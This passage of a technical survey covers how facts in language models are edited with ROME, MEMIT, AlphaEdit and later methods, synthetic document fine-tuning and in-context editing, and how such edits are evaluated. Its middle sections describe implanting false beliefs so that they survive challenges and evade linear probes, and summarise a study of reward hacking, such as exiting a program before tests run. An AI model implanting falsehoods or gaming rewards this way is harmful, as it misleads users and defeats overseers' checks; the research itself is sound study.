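The model currently outputs $Wk_* = (1,1)$, so the gap is $(2,0)$. Since $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25,\,1)$, the denominator is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$ and $\Lambda = (2,0)/1.25 = (1.6,\,0)$. The change is

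$$\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1.6\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.4&1.6\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edited matrix maps $(1,1)$ to $(3,1)$, as required. The output for the frequent key $(1,0)$ shifts by 0.4, while the output for the rare key $(0,1)$ shifts by 1.6. With the identity matrix in place of $C$, both would shift by 1.

Both versions write the new fact, but the one with $C$ disturbs the old facts less overall. Over the five keys from ordinary text, the squared changes add up to $4 \times 0.4^2 + 1.6^2 = 3.2$ with $C$ and $4 \times 1^2 + 1^2 = 5$ without it. With $C$, ROME concentrates the disturbance on a direction that ordinary text rarely uses, so a fact that depends on that direction is disturbed more than it would be without $C$.

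#### What ROME achieved

Meng and colleagues (2022) tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements to which models initially assign low probability. They scored efficacy (whether the edit works for the original prompt), generalisation (whether it also works for paraphrases) and locality (whether answers about similar subjects stay the same). Across 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% on efficacy, 96.4% on generalisation and 75.4% on locality, compared with 78.1% on locality for the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning also scored 100% on efficacy, but 40.4% on locality. They reported that every other method they tested either failed to generalise or changed answers about other subjects.

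These scores are fairly lenient because an edit passes if the new object is more probable than the old one, even if neither is the model's answer. The size of the difference is more informative. The new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points for the original prompts, but by 62.7 for paraphrases.

In one edit, Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model then wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, a detail that was not part of the edit. The researchers warn that edited models produce plausible but made-up details like this one. The model described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy both before and after the edit. An edit also works in only one direction, so changing the answer to the reverse question requires a second edit.

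### How MEMIT writes thousands of facts

A company that wants to update a model after an election may have hundreds of facts to change, which is too many for repeated ROME edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports that on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, ROME worked well for up to ten edits but started to deteriorate at 32. The paper's method, MEMIT, calculates one change for the whole batch.

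Let the columns of $K_1$ be the keys of the new facts and the columns of $M_1$ the values they should produce. ROME requires its new pair to hold exactly. MEMIT instead minimises the combined error on old and new pairs:

$$\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - M_0\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)K_1 - M_1\|^2.$$

Here $K_0$ and $M_0$ are the keys and values already stored. If $W$ was the best fit for the old pairs, the solution is

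$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\big(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top\big)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - WK_1.$$

$R$ is the difference between the wanted and current values, and $C_0$ has the same role as $C$ in ROME. MEMIT estimates $C_0$ as the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a user-chosen $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ protects old facts more but makes new ones harder to write. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, with a hard constraint in ROME and a soft one in MEMIT.

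The worked example shows the difference. With $C_0 = C$ and the same single fact, MEMIT's change is approximately

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.22&0.89\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two directions again shift in the ratio 1 to 4, but the output for $k_*$ is now $(2.11,\,1)$ instead of $(3,1)$. MEMIT stops short of the full change because making it would disturb the old facts too much.

MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers. In GPT-J, these are layers 3 to 8, chosen using causal tracing. For each fact, MEMIT first finds a layer 8 hidden state at the subject's last token that would make the model give the new answer. It then edits the layers in ascending order. The edit to layer 3 is meant to supply one-sixth of the needed change, the edit to layer 4 one-fifth of what remains, and so on, until the edit to layer 8 is meant to supply the rest. MEMIT runs the model again after each edit because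 changing one layer alters the inputs to all later ones. This also means that later layers can make up some of the difference if an earlier edit falls short of its target.

After MEMIT inserted 10,000 true facts from the question-answering dataset zsRE into GPT-J, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the original questions and 89.7% of the paraphrases. When ROME was applied 10,000 times instead, the figures were 21.0% and 19.6%. The model's accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6% after MEMIT, close to its original 27.0%, but only 0.9% after ROME. MEMIT's results on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, were somewhat weaker but still good. In 2022, 10,000 edits was about a hundred times more than earlier methods had handled.

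The batch took 7.4 hours, mostly because the program searched for each fact's target hidden state separately. With only a few edits, ROME generalised better to paraphrases, which Meng and colleagues attribute to its hard constraint.

### How AlphaEdit protects existing knowledge

MEMIT's test assumed the user knew all 10,000 facts at the start. In practice, facts change at different times, so a model's maintainer has to edit it repeatedly. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AlphaEdit* that methods like MEMIT give too little weight to old knowledge in this setting, and that damage to that knowledge accumulates until the model fails. Their method, AlphaEdit, restricts each weight change to directions orthogonal to the keys of preserved facts.

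These directions form the null space of $K_0$. If every row of $\Delta$ lies in this space, then $\Delta K_0 = 0$ and the edited matrix gives the same outputs as before for all the preserved keys. To find the null space, AlphaEdit collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and computes the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. Each eigenvalue measures how large the preserved keys' components are along its eigenvector. Since eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, AlphaEdit keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.01 as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$. The projection $P = \hat U\hat U^\top$ then removes the part of any key that lies along the other eigenvectors.

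With $P$ in place, the method no longer needs a penalty for changing old facts. It minimises

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2.$$

The first term measures the error on the new facts, whose wanted values are $V_1$. The second keeps the change small, and the third protects facts from earlier edits, whose keys are the columns of $K_p$. The solution resembles MEMIT's:

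$$\Delta P = RK_1^\top P\,\big(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I\big)^{-1}.$$

The projection has to be computed only once, and Fang and colleagues point out that it adds a single line to existing code.

In the worked example, ordinary text uses both directions, so strictly speaking neither is free. Suppose that AlphaEdit protects only the frequent direction $(1,0)$. The change must then act entirely through $(0,1)$, and without the penalty on its size it is

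$$\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The frequent key's output doesn't change, but the rare key's output changes by 2. The table compares the methods on this example, using the same five keys from ordinary text.

| Method | Shift for frequent key | Shift for rare key | Output for $k_*$ (target: 3, 1) | Total squared change to old outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring $C$ | 1 | 1 | (3, 1) | 5 |
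| ROME | 0.4 | 1.6 | (3, 1) | 3.2 |
| MEMIT | 0.22 | 0.89 | (2.11, 1) | 0.99 |
| AlphaEdit, without the size penalty | 0 | 2 | (3, 1) | 4 |
| AlphaEdit, with the size penalty | 0 | 1 | (2, 1) | 1 |

ROME's formula guarantees the smallest total effect on old outputs of any change that reaches the target exactly. AlphaEdit has a larger total effect but leaves the protected direction unchanged, which is a good tradeoff if the protected directions carry most of what the model needs. With the size penalty, AlphaEdit goes only halfway to the target here because the key is so short. If the key's component in the free direction were three times as long, the edit would close 90% of the gap.

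#### Results after repeated edits

Fang and colleagues applied 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on efficacy and 94.2% on generalisation, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT. AlphaEdit also preserved the model's scores on six general language tasks through 3,000 edits.

The advantage depends on the model. The next table shows CounterFact results for GPT-J, which the developers tested with all three methods. The results for 2,000 edits come from Fang and colleagues, and the others come from the ROME and MEMIT papers. The unedited model's locality score was about 83% in each paper.

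| Method | Edits to the same model | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1 | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |
| ROME | 2,000 | 57.5% | 54.2% | 52.1% |
| ROME | 10,000 | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | 2,000, in batches of 100 | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| MEMIT | 10,000, in one batch | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 2,000, in batches of 100 | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% |

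These scores only compare two objects, so a broken model that chooses between them at random would score about 50%. ROME's results after 10,000 edits are therefore no better than chance. The two MEMIT rows show that how edits are batched can matter as much as how many there are. MEMIT preserved more with 10,000 edits in one batch than with 2,000 in twenty batches, though the two papers' setups may differ in other ways. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit's main advantage over MEMIT is in locality.

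The AlphaEdit paper's headline claim is an average improvement of 36.7%, but its detailed comparison with the best competing method gives smaller average gains of 12.5% in efficacy and 16.8% in generalisation. The paper also says the projection leaves the model's output on preserved knowledge unchanged. The proof covers only the sampled keys, and it holds only approximately when small eigenvalues are treated as zero. On Llama 3, the locality score fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, so many facts about neighbouring subjects were evidently not protected.

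### Methods that reach longer sequences

AlphaEdit computes its projection before the first edit and never updates it, so its only protection for earlier edits is a penalty that grows as edits accumulate. *EvoEdit* (2025) updates the projection after every batch, removing the directions that the latest keys used. Lyu, Gu and colleagues tested this on up to 10,000 edits.

Each update leaves fewer directions for later edits, and some researchers consider strict projection too restrictive from the start. *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for editing long passages of text, uses projection only to protect earlier edits. For the model's original knowledge, it returns to a penalty that allows larger changes in rarely used directions. For a single key, the shift in each direction is proportional to the key's component there divided by how heavily ordinary text uses that direction.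 The same rule made ROME shift the rare direction four times as far in the worked example. Liu and colleagues tested sequences of only 500 edits, though each edit was a whole passage rather than one fact.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the largest numbers of edits with *UltraEdit*, which drops much of the original procedure, including the search for the subject's last token and the optimisation of a target value. For each edit, they run the model once on the question and correct answer, and record a hidden state at the answer's position and the gradient, which indicates how the output should change. They rescale these vectors using a mean and standard deviation updated throughout the sequence of edits, then solve a least-squares problem similar to MEMIT's. When they stopped updating the mean and standard deviation, average efficacy after 20,000 edits fell from 84.5% to 1.1%.

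After two million edits, UltraEdit's efficacy was between 80.7% and 83.5% on four models with six to eight billion parameters. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes *StableEdit*, which refines UltraEdit by preparing the running statistics with practice edits and correcting for correlations between dimensions. After 500,000 edits on another dataset, its efficacy was 71 to 75%, about three to five points above UltraEdit's. StableEdit takes about 0.1 seconds per edit on Llama 3 8B, compared with six seconds for AlphaEdit.

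Llama 3 answered about 27% of the dataset's supposedly unrelated questions correctly before the two million edits and 78% afterwards. A method that changed only the requested facts would have left this score near 27%. The edits may have taught the model what form of answer the dataset expects, or some of the unrelated questions may overlap with other facts in the edit sequence. Some of the measured success may therefore come from general training on the dataset rather than from two million separate corrections. Gu and colleagues tested general abilities only up to 20,000 edits.

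Scores for the same method can differ greatly between papers. On zsRE with Llama 3, Ma and colleagues report 86% efficacy for AlphaEdit after 20,000 edits, whereas *MEMOIR* (2025) reports 2% after 7,000. It is therefore safer to compare methods within one study, and preferably to test them on the model to be edited.

### Whether tracing shows where to edit

UltraEdit works without causal tracing, which raises the question of whether locate-then-edit methods need the "locate" step. Hase and colleagues had already tested this directly, reasoning that if tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best in the layers where that fact's trace is strongest.

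"Does Localization Inform Editing?" applied causal tracing to 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then used ROME to replace each fact at different layers. It measured success by how far an edit raised the new object's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, yet ROME could still change them by editing within that range.

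Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in editing success each factor explained. The edited layer alone explained 94.7%, and the strength of the trace alone explained 1.6%. Adding the trace to the layer raised the total to 94.8%. They found much the same with MEMIT, fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and another tracing method.

ROME's average success was at least 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. The 94.7% may therefore largely reflect the difference between the last layer and the others. But this cannot account for the whole result. Across all the editing methods and tasks tested, the choice of layer explained an average of only 58.5% of the variation, yet the trace never added more than 3.2 points.

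Those tasks included strengthening and erasing facts, where knowing a fact's location might seem more useful than it is for overwriting. The trace helped most when the researchers trained the model to give the correct answer even with noise added to the subject. This task closely resembles causal tracing and has little practical use. Even there, using one good layer for all facts worked better than following each fact's trace.

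This finding seems to conflict with the ROME paper by Meng and colleagues, in which edits generalised best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found the strongest effects. The two findings are compatible because the ROME comparison used averages over many facts. The same layers can, on average, show strong traces and be good places to edit, even though the trace of an individual fact can't be used to tell where to edit it.

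The ROME paper also offers a possible explanation, which is that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact equally well. If so, an editor could write a new answer into layer 6 even if the model had originally stored the old one in layer 17. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add. But they point out that it is surprising that facts can enter in so many places, because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, and arbitrarily rearranging a transformer's layers does great damage.

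Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows which hidden states carry a fact while the model runs, but not which weights to change. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong. It helped identify the subject's last token as a good place to edit, although the evidence for this also comes from averages. Their experiments covered short English prompts and models with up to six billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger models.

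In practice, it is therefore better to choose layers by trying edits on a sample of facts than by tracing each fact separately. A successful edit at a certain layer is also not good evidence that the model stored the original answer there, because ROME can change a fact in layers where tracing finds little sign of it.

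## Changing a fact by training on documents or supplying it in the prompt

A direct weight edit changes one association, such as the city where the Space Needle is located, and any wider consequences have to follow from that change. The two main alternatives are synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains the model on thousands of generated documents that all treat the new fact as true, and in-context editing, which puts the fact in the prompt.

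### How SDF works

Wang and colleagues introduced SDF in April 2025 on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) later tested it against other ways of changing a fact. The paper's version starts with a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world where the fact holds, including background, supporting evidence and consequences. These details settle questions the bare fact leaves open. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the Earth's year might change length, or some other mechanism might preserve it.

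A language model then lists types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, proposes specific documents of each type, writes them, and revises them. The researchers generated 40,000 documents per fact, averaging about 500 tokens each. This cost about $80 per fact with the model they used for most experiments.

Next, they put a short fixed tag at the start of every synthetic document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Finally, they fine-tune the model on the mixture with LoRA, using next-token prediction as in pretraining. For a synthetic document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, of which the first $m$ form the tag, the loss is

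$$L = -\sum_{t=m+1}^{n} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The model reads the tag but isn't trained to produce it, so it can learn to bring up the subject after the tag rather than everywhere. Without the tag and the web pages, models tended to mention the implanted subject where it didn't belong. For instance, a model trained on false claims about an ALS drug might cite that drug when someone asks how regulators assess treatments for rare diseases. Using both greatly reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

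Variety in the documents mainly affects how widely the model applies the fact. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. More variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its reasoning about related matters. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's results with varied biographies.

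Documents also worked better when they stated the fact clearly and agreed with the universe context. Their realism hardly mattered. Even a notice at the top of every document saying that its contents were false had little effect, except on the least plausible facts. However, training on conversations in which the model was told to pretend that the fact was true did prevent the model from learning to treat it as true.

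### A test with 24 false facts

Slocum and colleagues chose 24 false facts in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious (contradicts basic knowledge) | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle (a plausible technical falsehood) | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
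| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The December 2024 uprising against Syria's Assad government failed |

The researchers implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B and compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one.

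The tests measured how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining, which the researchers call belief depth. Some tests checked whether the model used the fact without being asked about it. If the implanted fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model might be asked to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each response was consistent with the implanted fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

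Other tests challenged the fact by warning the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, having it critique a text that assumed the fact, or having it debate the fact with another model over four turns. The last group of tests probed the model's hidden states.

| Test | System prompt | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | Uses the fact, except egregious ones | Mostly fails | Uses the fact, except egregious ones |
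| Implications and rough estimates | Uses the fact | Mostly fails | Uses the fact |
| Warning about false training | Belief falls sharply | Fails | Belief falls slightly |
| Critique of a text | Often rejects the fact | Fails | Keeps all but the least plausible facts |
| Debate | Often abandons the fact | Fails | Usually keeps the fact |
| Ordinary truth probe | Most facts register as true | Performs poorly | Most facts register as true |
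| Probe trained to expose implanted facts | Detects them | Detects them | Misses the most plausible ones |

The Kansas fact, about an amendment that voters actually rejected, shows the difference. After the warning about false training, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model gave the true result. In the debate, the SDF model supported the false result with more invented details. The prompted model eventually called its story "problematic" but didn't give the correct result.

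Success with events after the training cutoff is the weakest evidence in the study. The real events were mostly surprising, so the false versions, in which those events never happened, were often more plausible to the unedited model.

More thinking did not undo SDF either. The researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3 32B and had it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. None of four ways of lengthening its thinking consistently weakened the false facts, and the model changed which version of a fact it supported in at most about 10% of cases. In one response, it noted that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. These results may reflect how developers train models to reason more than how firmly SDF implants a fact, because that training gives models little practice in questioning what they have stored.

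#### What the probes add

The ordinary probe learned to separate true from false statements about general knowledge. For both prompting and SDF, it usually classified the implanted false fact as true and the original fact as false.

The second probe was a stricter test. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had not edited. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects to separate true from false statements and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. It detected most of the false facts but missed all the SDF facts about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

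The model may still believe a false fact that the probe detects. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and the probe seems to have relied partly on whether a statement looked normal or surprising. The probe's failures to detect false facts are more informative, since they suggest that SDF can make some of these facts indistinguishable from genuine knowledge to a linear probe.

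### Why prompted facts spread widely but collapse

A system prompt adds a claim to the model's context but leaves the true fact stored in the weights. If nothing casts doubt on the claim, the model can use it in a budget or a program like any other information in the prompt. Challenging the claim can make the model fall back on the stored fact.

Two experiments support this explanation. A model told to pretend that a fact was true did well on direct questions but poorly when also asked to scrutinise its reasoning. In scenarios where acting on the false fact would cause real harm, it dropped many facts that SDF models kept, especially those in the two middle grades of plausibility.

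The ordinary probe would not have revealed this weakness, because it classified most prompted facts as true. Its readings fell much more for prompted facts than for SDF facts when the model also received the warning about false training. A probe reading taken without a challenge is therefore weak evidence that the model will still represent a fact as true when challenged.

Strong evidence in the context can also override facts implanted by SDF. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the real world, SDF models became much less likely to give the false answer. An unedited model shifted about as far towards a false fact when the search results supported it, so the cause is probably a general sensitivity to authoritative documents. This would matter most to someone implanting a falsehood in a model with web access, because a search should usually support the correction of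 an outdated fact.

### Why AlphaEdit did poorly

AlphaEdit replaces one object with another, but the study's facts were whole narratives, so Slocum and colleagues split each universe context into single-sentence claims and rewrote every claim as a subject, an old object and a new one. Many claims did not fit this form well. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" is short enough to edit, but it doesn't identify the amendment, so the model cannot connect the claim to the rest of the story.

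Adding the missing context causes another problem, because AlphaEdit takes its key from the hidden state at the subject's last token, which also reflects everything before it in the sentence. If the subject follows a long introduction, the edit attaches the new object to that whole opening, and a question phrased differently may not produce a similar enough key. Using more rewrites of each claim did not consistently help.

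The comparison therefore shows that AlphaEdit is a poor tool for implanting a narrative. It gives much less evidence about replacing a single object, the task Fang and colleagues designed the method for. SDF also had an advantage because the researchers developed their pipeline on Llama 3 70B.

### Where SDF fails

Facts that contradict basic knowledge remained fragile. The model trained on cubic gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. The probability that the unedited model gave to the false answer in a two-option question was a good predictor of success, explaining around 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. Someone planning to use SDF could measure this probability before generating any documents.

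SDF works across model sizes. In three families of open models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, implanted facts held at least as firmly in larger models as in smaller ones. There is less evidence about the effect of an implanted belief during later training, and the clearest test so far failed.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model gets its training reward through a trick, such as making a program exit before any tests can run. Models that learn such tricks can become misaligned more broadly. In earlier work, describing the tricks as acceptable in the prompt prevented this, so Jose and Stastny tried to implant the same message beforehand by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws.

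The model then endorsed the message under direct questioning, hostile prompts and debate. But after reinforcement learning taught it to reward hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. Supplying the message in the prompt during training did prevent the increase in misalignment, as in the earlier work.

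In a second experiment, they used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, and models that learned to reward hack adopted those views. They conclude that SDF can create a new association but does not easily override an existing one. The acceptability of reward hacking is a question of values, so the result may not carry over to facts such as the capital of Australia. It does show that a model can pass the belief tests without the implanted belief shaping later training as intended.

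### Fine-tuning on new facts and hallucination

Even before SDF, researchers suspected that training a model on facts it did not know would teach it to make things up. Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) by varying how many of the fine-tuning questions and answers contained facts new to the model. The model learned the new facts more slowly than those it already had. As it learned them, its errors on facts it had previously answered correctly rose roughly in proportion. Stopping the training early avoided much of the harm, since the model had not yet learned most of the new facts.

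SDF overcomes the slow learning by using many varied documents, but later studies still found related damage. *What happens when you train models on false facts* compares truth scores for unrelated statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China" and "Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*." In an eight-billion-parameter model, training on a single false fact shrank the average gap between the scores of true and false statements from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Implausibility can't be the only cause, because a plausible claim about a new dwarf planet reduced the gap to 0.73, while the cake claim reduced it only to 0.78.

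Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found something similar when they asked Qwen3 8B whether people, places and things were real or fictional. Their score was the average probability of "real" for real entities minus the average for invented ones, so a perfect score would be 1. After SDF on a single fact, the model was clearly worse at telling the two apart. Its scores on three standard ability tests hardly changed, so running only those tests would not have revealed the damage.

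Both these studies implanted falsehoods, whereas Gekhman and colleagues used true facts that the model had not learned. It is unclear how much damage SDF would do if the documents described a true update.

### Putting the fact in the prompt

In-context editing works on any model that accepts a prompt, including commercial models whose weights users cannot access. The simplest version states the new fact before the question. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues introduced a more elaborate method called IKE, which adds three kinds of example. Suppose the user wants the model to answer that Brazil's official language is Spanish. The prompt would include:

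- copy examples, which state the new fact directly
- update examples, which express it in other words, so that the model also applies it to paraphrased questions
- retain examples, which give related facts that should stay the same, such as that English is an official language of Canada.

To build the prompt, a program converts the request into a vector, finds the stored examples with the most similar vectors, and places them before the question. Their selection and number matter. Nafee, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization*, compared four methods on 100 CounterFact edits. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

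| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the fact | 61% | 34% | 43% | 2.0 |
| Reasoning step by step about the fact | 70% | 33% | 40% | 2.0 |
| IKE | 76% | 67% | 76% | 6.5 |
| IKE with a trained retriever | 89% | 81% | 66% | 3.8 |

The trained retriever is a small model that selects which "retain" examples to include. Training rewards it when the language model gives the new answer, but not for including examples that protect other facts. This probably explains why locality fell from 76% to 66% while the other two scores rose.

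*Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by changing the reward to

$$r = E - \lambda_P(1-P) - \lambda_R(1-R),$$

where $E$, $P$ and $R$ equal 1 if the model answers the edited question, a paraphrase and a neighbouring question as intended, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda_P$ and $\lambda_R$ set the penalties for failing the last two. The new retriever also chooses among all three kinds of example and decides their order. On Llama 3.2 3B, it raised locality from 41.0% to 63.4% and efficacy from 87.1% to 91.1%, while generalisation slipped from 79.1% to 77.7%.

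Locality is low even though the method changes no weights. The tests put the edit in the prompt even when the question was about something else. A practical system could avoid this by first deciding whether the question needs the new fact.

### Selecting the fact when someone asks

He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, propose a method that does this, called selective contextual reasoning (SCR). The maintainer keeps the updates as ordinary text outside the model. When a question arrives, SCR proceeds as follows:

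1. A retriever finds the stored texts most relevant to the question.
2. The language model judges whether they bear on it.
3. If they do, the model answers with the texts in its prompt. If not, it receives only the question and answers from its stored knowledge.

SCR needs no training, and correcting an update means changing a line of text. Even a thousand updates don't accumulate in the weights. He and colleagues identify such accumulation as the main weakness of weight editing. They compared SCR with ten editing methods on three models of seven to eight billion parameters. No editing method did well on efficacy, generalisation, locality and portability together, and most deteriorated sharply as edits accumulated. SCR achieved a better balance across all four.

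SCR's accuracy depends on retrieval, though. If the retriever misses the right text, or the model wrongly dismisses it, the user gets the old answer with no sign that an update exists. This is most likely when a question refers to the changed fact only indirectly. Suppose the maintainer has stored the name of a country's new president, and someone asks which school the president's grandchild attends. The retriever has to connect the question with the update, and the model then needs information about the new president's family. Maintainers can rarely collect all such related facts when they record a change, as He and colleagues point out.

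### When the prompt and the weights disagree

Finding the right text is not always enough, because the model may still give its stored answer. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three models with eight to nine billion parameters on passages in which they had replaced the original answer with another. They then selected the questions that a model still answered with the original. A prompting method got the models to follow the passage in only 7.5% to 22.8% of these cases, depending on the model and dataset. Because the passage had already failed once on these questions, the figures don't show how often models ignore supplied facts in general.

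Steering worked better. An existing method that adjusts many sparse autoencoder features at once succeeded in 49% to 70% of cases on one of the datasets. Zhang and colleagues found that many of those features contributed little or interfered. Their own method adjusts only a few features that many others activate (eight in Gemma 2 9B), and it improved accuracy by an average of 18% over the best earlier steering method. But steering requires access to hidden states, so it lacks one of the main advantages of in-context editing.

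A user without that access can change where the fact appears in the context. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a description of the true world or a false one influenced Llama least when it was in the system prompt and most when it was presented as a simulated web search result. A maintainer might therefore do better to present updates as retrieved documents. But the model's greater trust in such documents also makes it vulnerable to false ones, so the collection of updates has to be reliable.

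Training can also make a model more likely to accept facts from its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on documents about many different facts, each preceded by a tag containing the fact it assumed. They then put a new fact in the tag and asked simple questions about it. In 9% of responses, the original model used the new fact without mentioning the prompt. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The method was less robust than using SDF on the individual fact, especially when a user repeatedly disputed the answer, but it required only one round of training for any number of later facts.

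Much of the original model's low score came from a strict standard. When the model did use a supplied fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. Sutradhar and Roger counted this as a failure because they wanted the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge, but naming the source is useful to someone who only needs an up-to-date answer.

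## Testing whether an edit replaced the old fact

An edited model that gives the new answer may no longer store the old one, or it may still store the old one and have learned only to say something else when a particular name comes up. Researchers use increasingly demanding tests to tell these cases apart. In the weakest tests, they repeat the edited question. In stronger ones, they ask about the new fact's consequences, put the fact in a different form, or make the model choose between the two answers.

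### The edited question and its paraphrases

An edited model can score well on efficacy and generalisation, the usual measures of success, because it already knew the answer before the edit. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found that Llama 2 7B scored between 37% and 61% on three common editing datasets before any editing. They therefore built a benchmark that tests each model only on questions it had answered wrongly, so every unedited model starts at zero. One form of fine-tuning that scored almost 100% on the older datasets scored only about 60% on this benchmark with two of the three models.

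Teacher forcing can also make an edit look more successful than it is. In this scoring method, the tester gives the model the correct earlier tokens and checks what it predicts at each position, whereas in ordinary use the model continues from its own earlier tokens. Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" when someone asks who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. If the model starts with "Albert" in ordinary use, it will probably get the rest wrong too. Under teacher forcing, it is still given "Wilhelm Conrad" before it has to predict "Röntgen". If each name is one token, it can score two out of three even though its own answer would have been wrong.

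Teacher forcing resembles first-token cueing, which corrected many errors without any editing. It is appealing partly because it is fast. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the model processes the whole answer in a single pass.

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much teacher forcing can inflate scores. On Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 96.16% on efficacy with teacher forcing and 78.00% without it. On paraphrases, it scored 92.09% and 67.80%. But the unedited model's efficacy score also fell without teacher forcing, from 45.74% to 18.10%. In this case, teacher forcing exaggerated how often the edited model answered correctly but not how much the edit helped, since AlphaEdit's efficacy gain over the unedited model was 50 points with teacher forcing and 60 points without it.

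*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) changed several parts of the scoring procedure together. Its benchmark, QAEdit, contains 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets. Each model was edited only on questions it had answered incorrectly. Conventional scoring gave an average efficacy of 95.6% across six methods and three models. The average dropped to 38.9% when the models saw instructions before the question, generated their own tokens and decided when to stop, and another model graded the answers. Scores on zsRE, an older dataset, fell almost as far, from 95.6% to 43.8%, so the new questions were not the main cause.

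Two methods that store edits in added modules pull the average down, with scores between 1% and 22% on QAEdit. ROME and MEMIT did considerably better on Llama 3 8B, at 69.1% and 64.9%. Yang and colleagues also changed one part of the scoring at a time on 3,000 questions:

| Change in scoring | Prompt | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| From teacher forcing to the model's own tokens | Question only | 98.5% → 96.7% | 96.5% → 92.9% |
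| From teacher forcing to the model's own tokens | Instructions and question | 93.0% → 85.1% | 90.7% → 78.6% |
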